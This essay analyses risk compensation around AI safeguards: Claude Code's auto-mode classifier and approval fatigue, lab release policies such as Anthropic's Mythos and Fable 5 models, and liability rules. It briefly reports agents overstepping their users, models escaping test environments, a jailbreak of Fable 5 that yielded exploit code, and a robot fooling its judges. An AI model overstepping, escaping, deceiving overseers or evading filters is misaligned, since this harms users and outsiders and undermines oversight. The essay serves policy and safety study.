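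Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. Its default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or changing resources that colleagues share. Those rules should stop an agent from posting applicants' records on a public site, but they wouldn't stop it from sending out a report on an applicant that includes someone else's criminal conviction, because the company asked it to send reports.

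### Trust grows with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

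These figures show people trusting the agent more with experience. They don't show an effect of guardrails, because the study compared users by experience rather than by the protections they had. If anything, experienced users gave up a protection, since full auto-approval removes a check. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise may only reflect the time users took to change that setting. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to automate from the start.

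Skill seems to matter as well as familiarity. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an instruction from an expert typically led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice.

Anthropic thinks the experienced users were supervising differently, not less. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in works well for a bad edit, which the programmer can undo, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. Anthropic sampled nearly one million actions that agents took through its public interface for businesses and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Those actions probably reach other people more often than the rest do.

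### When a classifier takes over

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for many Claude Code users, under the name "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans much more closely than permission requests.

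To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

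The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". A programmer protecting a real project would probably do better, but she would have to do much better to match the classifier.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude Code overstepped what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, but a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the checks. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

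### Less harm per session, more code

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Business users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted to a project).

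A fall from 6.3% to 2.4% is a cut of 62%, so by the earlier rule total harm would rise only if activity grew more than 2.6-fold. With 25% more activity, total harm falls by 52%. On these figures, the offset for auto mode looks small, because the extra activity cancels only about 15% of the safety gain.

A weakness of the calculation is that 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Auto-mode sessions run longer without a person stepping in, so the safety system may flag more of them. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming the number of sessions grows in line with pull requests.

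| Assumption about auto mode | Sessions with serious harm, compared with manual approval |
|---|---|
| Same number of sessions, flagged equally often | 38% |
| 25% more sessions, flagged equally often | 48% |
| 25% more sessions, flagged twice as often | 95% |
| 25% more sessions, flagged three times as often | 143% |

If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions 2.1 times as often, the advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates for the two modes.

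Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions include more of the work where a mistake could be serious, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The 25% figure has a similar problem, since teams that adopt a new feature early may already have been speeding up.

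Outsiders barely appear in the data. The severity scale runs from a mistake that the user can undo on her own machine to irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all the company's source code. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7 out of 10. Those rows might hold a stranger's medical appointments, but the scale doesn't record who was harmed. The sessions also came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data.

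Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and gains when people use it more, did the comparison of real sessions itself, and that comparison is the only part of the testing that bears on total harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided a more independent test by trying to get simulated harmful actions past the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The change in the default mode could provide better evidence. Individual subscribers and small teams got auto mode by default in August, while large companies had to opt in for at least some weeks longer. A researcher could compare the two groups before and after the change, much as economists compared states that passed seat-belt laws in different years. Many users would have switched only because the default did, so people choosing their own mode would distort the results much less. The researcher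 would still need a count of harm outside the companies, which isn't available from session logs.

### What programmers do inside a sandbox

Companies offer sandboxes partly so that people will let agents do more. In the full title of *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic promises to make Claude Code "more secure and autonomous".

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% said the same about safeguards that constrain risky actions. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention when an agent was in a controlled environment.

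This is the closest thing to direct evidence that sandboxes change people's behaviour, but it relies on self-reports. Some of the change is also sensible, because a programmer loses little by letting an agent make a few mistakes that can't affect anything outside the sandbox.

The finished code still leaves the sandbox, however. A programmer who stopped reading closely because the agent was isolated may ship a fault to thousands of people who have never heard of the sandbox. Sandboxes and classifiers of dangerous commands aren't designed to find ordinary bugs. The 25% increase in pull requests could therefore expose outsiders to more faulty software even if the agent never ran a harmful command.

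In a larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 programmers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work and which safeguards they used. They tested 110 pairings of a kind of work with a safeguard and found no significant link between safeguard use and independence in any of them. If safeguards made people bolder, those who used them should have given their agents more independence. But cautious people may both install more safeguards and give their agents less independence, which would hide such an effect.

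Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade programmers to give agents more independence. In 59% of the answers, people asked for firmer limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo its mistakes. So the programmers expect to compensate for such protections by giving agents more independence, although the survey doesn't show them doing this with the protections they already have.

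The survey's other results are more worrying for outsiders. Programmers who gave agents more freedom tended to check permission requests less closely. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than people who hadn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. About a third of the programmers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other programmers did.

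Some of this behavior has causes other than risk compensation. A third of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permissions over time, and several interviewees blamed tiredness or deadlines. One said he wouldn't read anything if he had three hours to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Researchers should also be wary of treating them as evidence of risk compensation, since a person who clicks "approve" without reading may feel no safer than before.

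### Whether reassurance reduces checking

Experiments can in principle separate fatigue from a feeling of safety. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

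The people who wrote rules were the least protected. About 60% of the unwanted actions went through in their group, compared with about 40% among people asked to approve each action. The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved most of the unwanted actions themselves. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they faced fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. But Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

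*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flagged possible problems in chatbots' answers, such as invented facts or excessive confidence. Forty-five people used chatbots for a week with the flags hidden, then for a week with them visible. They reported less of five kinds of checking when the flags were visible, but only the decline in how often they looked for other viewpoints was statistically significant. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Another said that without the tool "I sometimes don't think to check".

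An unflagged answer could still be a bad one. In a trial before the study, the tool agreed with the researchers on whether a conversation contained a problem only 75% of the time. But the study had no control group, and people may have asked about different things in the second week. Their chat logs also show a slight difference in the opposite direction, with people questioning or correcting the chatbot after 10.8% of visible flags and 8.7% of hidden ones, though this could be due to chance.

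Warnings can reassure people too. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with an agent that had been secretly tampered with. Among those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who were interrupted by an alert. Yet people who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the problem often came away trusting the agent more. One said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety".

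Li and colleagues give two different sets of group sizes, so the percentages are uncertain. Every participant saw some kind of warning, so the study can't show whether a warning is ever worse than none. The stronger warnings did participants more good than harm during the study. The added trust would matter if they later used an agent without alerts.

Descriptions of an agent may have a similar effect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which overly positive descriptions of a system's performance led people to overrate it and rely on it too much, even when their results got worse. A cleaner test of risk compensation would give everyone the same agent and tell only half of them that a filter was checking its work.

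### The person who clicked "approve"

A human approver can protect a company even when she catches no mistakes, because she can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article that the human nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had little control over what it did. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although confusing instruments or automation had helped to cause them.

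In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of programmers worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Approval requests can be too frequent or too unclear for users to make informed decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A short command can run a long script, so even a programmer who reads the whole request may not know what it will do. The study covers only reports of failures, so it doesn't show how often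 approval works.

If the programmer takes all the blame, her employer has less reason to slow down and the agent's vendor has less reason to write clearer requests. This doesn't help an injured outsider, since an individual programmer can rarely pay much in damages.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on a human in the driver's seat to step in. The driver wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers.

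### Drivers who supervise, and cars without drivers

Ordinary motorists now do a version of that driver's job when they use *partial automation*, which steers the car and keeps its distance from the one ahead while the driver is supposed to watch and be ready to take over. In a small study that IIHS and MIT researchers published in 2020, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with such a system as at the start. Like the experienced users of Claude Code, they relaxed as they got used to it. In 2024, IIHS reported little evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevents crashes.

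Automatic emergency braking has done better. IIHS found in 2022 that cars with automatic brakes that detect pedestrians hit them about 27% less often, although the system made no difference on unlit roads at night. The system rarely acts and leaves the driving to the driver, so drivers have little to notice and little reason to look away. Both are among the conditions Hedlund thought mattered. A classifier that quietly backed up an attentive programmer would resemble emergency braking, but auto mode is closer to partial automation because it takes over a task and leaves the person to watch.

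Waymo's robotaxis, which go further and remove the driver, also protect people outside the car. In 2025, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in four American cities with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Per mile, the robotaxis were in 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist.

More driving could offset some of that gain, since robotaxis travel empty between passengers and may attract people who would have taken a bus. But at these rates, pedestrian injuries would rise only if robotaxis drove more than 12.5 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced, and cyclist injuries only if they drove more than about 5.6. The estimates come from Waymo's own staff and depend on a correction for minor crashes that human drivers never report. They are less informative about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably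 over that distance. Still, a moderate error wouldn't reverse reductions this large.

A robotaxi avoids pedestrians with the same sensors and brakes that protect its passengers, which helps explain why both benefit. The company also suffers serious consequences when its car fails to avoid one. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival service, in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

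## Whether better safeguards lead laboratories to release more dangerous models

Better safeguards may persuade an AI laboratory to release a more capable model than it otherwise would. The laboratory would then be trading some of the safety gain for capability.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have led laboratories to release more dangerous models. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method makes models more reliable, so laboratories may feel comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

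OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. Between the rounds, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, whom it named (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Safeguarding the safeguards*, 2023). Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, and in practice it could not have sold GPT-4 without the second round.

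### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a *dangerous valley* between very unsafe models and very safe ones. A laboratory does not release a very unsafe model, because a disaster would cost it more than the model could earn. A very safe model does little harm once released. A model between these extremes can be safe enough for the laboratory to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society.

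Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn a laboratory $10 billion and a disaster would cost the laboratory $20 billion and outsiders $180 billion.

| Chance of disaster if released | Laboratory's expected gain from release | Released? | Outsiders' expected loss | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$2 billion | No | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $4 billion | Yes | $54 billion | −$50 billion |
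| 10% | $8 billion | Yes | $18 billion | −$10 billion |
| 3% | $9.4 billion | Yes | $5.4 billion | $4 billion |

The laboratory releases the model once the chance of disaster falls below 50%, but release does more good than harm only below 5%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% therefore raises outsiders' expected loss from zero to $54 billion, because the laboratory now releases the model. Further safety work reduces that loss, but even at 3% outsiders are worse off than if the model had stayed in the laboratory, unless they also benefit from it. Benefits to customers would narrow the range, here 5% to 50%, in which the laboratory releases a model that does more harm than good.

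A laboratory can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues still expect work on making AI behave as intended to be very beneficial overall, provided its supporters guard against such problems.

A philosophical paper, *AI Safety* (2024), makes a stronger argument with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and gets hurt worse. Similarly, a safety measure might only postpone an AI system's failure until the system is more powerful. The argument depends on the failure being certain, because if the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, the chalk may save her life.

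### Laboratories that hold nothing back

One reader of Trammell's post objected that a laboratory won't respond to better safety by taking more risk unless fear of an accident was restraining it. The reader thought the world might instead go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". Safety work would then be straightforwardly good, because laboratories would release the same models with or without it.

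With the table's figures, a laboratory that ignored the danger would release the model even with a 60% chance of disaster, at an expected cost to outsiders of $108 billion. Safety work that cut the chance to 30% would save them $54 billion of that. If the laboratory had been holding the model back, the same work would lead it to release the model, at an expected cost to outsiders of $54 billion.

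Trammell agreed in 2024 that laboratories were not showing much restraint, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Once a system offered enormous benefits along with large risks, a laboratory would have more reason to hold back, so better safety would have more effect on what it released.

### Policies that tie release to safeguards

By 2025 the leading laboratories had policies that required safeguards before some models could be released. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical" capability.

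Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for its models. When a model reaches a misuse-related level, the company must review the case that its safeguards are adequate before making it generally available. The revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stricter safeguards on models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 the company applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 at release because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included filters for requests about such weapons and better security against theft of the model.

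These policies let a laboratory release a capable model once its safeguards are good enough, so progress on safeguards can bring a release forward. That rule is sensible if the required safeguards keep harm to outsiders low. But if the laboratory sets the standard according to its own tolerance for risk, the rule can lead into the dangerous valley.

Competition can also weaken safety commitments. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

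### One model with two sets of users

Anthropic's Mythos models are a clear case in which safeguards determined a release. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it first had models of this class in February 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, it said it could not share the model with the public because hackers might use it to break into computer networks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). A small group of partners working on cyber defence had access.

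On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI among the subjects the model's filters look for. When a filter flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

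The two products share one model, so the safeguards largely explain why the public could use one and not the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company made the filters cautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some with harmless requests.

Within days, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic says a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

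Whether the release hurt outsiders depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. If it would have limited the model to vetted partners, opening it to everyone probably allowed some additional misuse. If it would have released the model anyway, the filters prevented a great deal of misuse. By the rule for harm per use, a filter that stops 99% of harmful attempts leaves outsiders better off unless attempts grow more than 100-fold. But Anthropic's figure applies only to the technique Amazon found, and a hacker can try others.

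The release could also protect outsiders if programmers used Fable 5 to find and fix flaws before criminals exploited them. Criminals may soon have had other tools anyway. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic judged a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The case shows that safeguards can widen access to a powerful model, but to show that outsiders were worse off, a researcher would need to compare the attacks the release made possible with the ones it prevented.

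### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

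Anthropic separately delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

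The objection that laboratories have nothing to take back is therefore much weaker for Anthropic than it was in 2024. By its own account, the company is holding models back and will release them when its classifiers improve. Its announcement provides little evidence about restraint at other laboratories. Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss, since the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

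How much outsiders gain from a better filter depends partly on how Anthropic uses it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. With a better filter, the company could catch 99% of dangerous requests and still block 5% of harmless ones, or keep catching 95% and cut mistaken blocks to 1%. Customers would prefer the second option, but it would make outsiders no safer per request. Amodei says rivals already use the strictness of Anthropic's biology filters as a selling point against it, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen them.

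In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On that account, confidence in safety affects more than individual releases, since Anthropic builds advanced AI partly because it thinks adequate safeguards are possible. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods, which makes their models less dangerous too.

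Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also encourages others to race, and he calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, outsiders may face more danger from rivals' models even if Anthropic guards its own well. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals or how much safer it makes them.

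### Dangers that filters don't reach

Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on other computers without the filters the developer uses on its public service. Better filters may therefore make a model safe enough to sell without reducing the danger from theft.

Employees can also use a model long before the public does. A pause in public release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models that broke into it had escaped from a test environment. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments. Laboratories use their models to build more capable ones. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for this, and Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

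Better filters could increase these dangers, because a laboratory that expects to be able to sell a very capable model has more reason to train it. Once the model is trained, thieves can try to steal it and employees can misuse it, even if the filters for customers work perfectly. Guest and colleagues therefore place a second dangerous valley at the decision to start or continue training.

Like the other filters, Fable 5's classifiers would miss ordinary mistakes such as reporting a false conviction. With a more capable model, the background-check company might also send more reports without checking them.

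### When safety work makes laboratories more cautious

Safety research can also uncover dangers. The reader who raised the restraint objection pointed out that much technical safety work, including tests of what models can do, helps people agree on how large the risks are. Agreement matters because the laboratory that most underestimates a risk is the most likely to go ahead.

Another reader thought AI developers and safety researchers disagreed mainly about the facts, and doubted that they wanted very different things. Trammell thought their values differed too, but agreed that their differences in belief could well matter more. If so, a convincing test result could change what a laboratory does even if its priorities stay the same.

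Several times in 2026, findings of this kind led someone to limit access to a model, though they did not make the model itself safer. Concern about Mythos's hacking ability kept it from the public in April. Amazon's report led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic's own assessment of its classifiers led the company to pause later releases.

Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use more human feedback to fix the early Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. Its bad behaviour alerted people to the problem of alignment without causing much harm. A fix might have reassured them and then failed on more capable systems.

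Tests can also reassure people. Anthropic said that US government researchers who tested Fable 5's new safeguards found them "extraordinarily strong". If a test misses a weakness, a good result can lead a laboratory to release a model too early. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, who have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a model is ready. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because customers used it through services the company could shut off, but it could not have recalled the model if people had downloaded copies.

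## Rules that keep the cost with those who take the risk

Anthropic chose to hold its models back, but a law can give less cautious companies a reason to do the same. The most direct way is strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause to outsiders, even if they took reasonable care.

### Paying without fault

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives a numerical example that fits a man walking a dog that bites. One walk is worth 40 to him, two are worth 60 in total, three 69 and four 71, and a fifth would lower the total. Without a leash, each walk causes expected harm of 15 to strangers. Using a leash costs him 3 per walk and cuts that harm to 10.

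| Rule | Uses a leash | Walks | Expected harm to strangers | Expected damages he pays | Net social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 4 | 60 | 0 | 11 |
| Negligence | Yes | 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 2 | 20 | 20 | 34 |

The negligence rule gets him to use the leash. But the third walk adds 9 to his enjoyment and costs him only 3, so he takes it even though it adds another 10 in expected harm to strangers. Under strict liability he would have to pay that 10, so he would skip the third walk.

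Strict liability would add the applicants' average loss of $2 to the background-check company's cost for each report. With the sandbox in place, the company would stop selling reports that bring in less than $2.80 above other costs. It would pay for applicants' losses even if the sandbox had not changed its behaviour, so strict liability also covers displacement. The company would also have a reason to take precautions that a court could never check, such as having employees read each match closely.

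Courts could in principle find someone negligent for doing too much of an activity. Shavell explains that they rarely do because they would need to know how much the activity was worth and how often the person had done it. An AI company's logs might show how often it did something, but not how much that was worth.

Strict liability has its own weakness when victims also affect the risk. If drivers compensate every careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no reason to walk less on dangerous roads. Shavell proved in 1980 that no rule based only on care and harm can give both injurers and victims the right incentives. This weakness matters little in the job applicant's case, because she can hardly protect herself by applying for fewer jobs.

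American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Under that requirement, an AI system could stop being subject to strict liability as its use spread, even as the total harm it caused grew.

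Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, wants courts to treat developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran the standard tests would probably owe nothing if someone got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

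Weil responds to the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that liability slows a developer only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. That is true if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. But a model that mainly helped people who never paid for it could be worth releasing even if the damages exceeded its revenue.

### A bond requirement in Texas

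Strict liability has less effect on a company that can't pay. One remedy is a *surety bond*, an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a limit, if a firm goes out of business and leaves damage behind. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas required such bonds from oil and gas producers.

Before the requirement, the smallest firms together produced 20% of the state's output but were responsible for almost all the wells abandoned without plugging. These wells can leak into groundwater. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect 68% of the penalties it imposed on producers, usually because the company had gone out of business.

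A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond or, for a few years, pay a steep annual fee. Before then, firms with clean records could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond. The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat amount such as $25,000 for up to ten wells. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, but sometimes 10% to 15% or more if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record. A firm with five average wells might pay $330 a year if it was low-risk and $2,475 if it was high-risk.

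Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal date depended on when it had first applied for one. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that renewed just before the rule took effect in early 2002 with firms that renewed just after. In an earlier version of the study, published in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, Boomhower (2015) estimated that the requirement drove out about 6% of producers, on top of the roughly 9% that would have left that year anyway. The effect was about 12% among the smallest fifth of firms and zero among the largest fifth. Departures stayed high for twelve months, until every firm had faced the rule, and then fell, a pattern that a drop in the oil price would be unlikely to produce.

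Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average. Firms abandoned fewer wells without plugging them, and blowouts and violations of water-protection rules also fell. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, so a general improvement in drilling is unlikely to explain the decline. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

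The requirement also made it harder for small firms to enter and stay in the business. Insurers could demand collateral as well as a premium, so a careful firm with little money might have had to close. A column in a Midland newspaper warned that the rule could ruin thousands of honest family businesses. The firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records, but the study doesn't show how many of them were worth keeping.

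Large producers can also escape cleanup costs by selling old wells to firms that can't afford to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Even at $20,000 a well, a $25,000 bond would cover only an eighth of the cost of plugging ten wells.

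An AI company could do something similar by handing its riskiest deployments to a small contractor. A bond for AI deployers would therefore have to be based on the harm a deployment could do, and the company that handed over the deployment might have to remain liable.

### Damages for near misses

No bond or insurance policy would cover an AI disaster that killed a million people. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would pay the victims' losses plus punitive damages based on how much worse the accident could easily have been.

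Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer the side effects and sue. Their injuries might be cheap to compensate, but a system that deceives people to reach its goal could do far more damage in another setting.

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and that a disaster would cost $5 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, charging $5 billion for each near miss covers the whole expected loss. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $500 billion, far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and says society may need a system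 of advance approval, like the one for new drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare. They might be, because a capable system could behave well until it had a chance to do something drastic.

The right amount of punitive damages would also be hard to prove, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about such probabilities. If one witness put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the damages would be $5 billion or $50 million, depending on which witness the court believed. A developer would struggle to decide how much to spend on safety if it couldn't predict which figure a court would choose. Large punitive damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would need mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

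In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil lists other harms that lawsuits would miss. Nobody is likely to have a claim if AI-generated misinformation distorts an election, or if one laboratory publishes details that lead its rivals to rush. Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws, and governments often can't be sued.

### Testing when liability has a limit

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) look for rules that work even when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. In their model, a developer decides how novel to make an AI algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to the public is less certain. The developer can test it on a small group first, which reveals the harm, or release it to everyone at once. The developer suffers the harm only as one member of the public, so in a population of a million it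 weighs only about a millionth of the total harm in its decision.

If algorithms need a regulator's approval, the regulator can block those that tests show to be harmful. But the developer still makes its algorithms too novel, because it earns the revenue from any that pass and bears almost none of the harm they do. Under full liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so it makes the same choices as a planner who cares about everyone.

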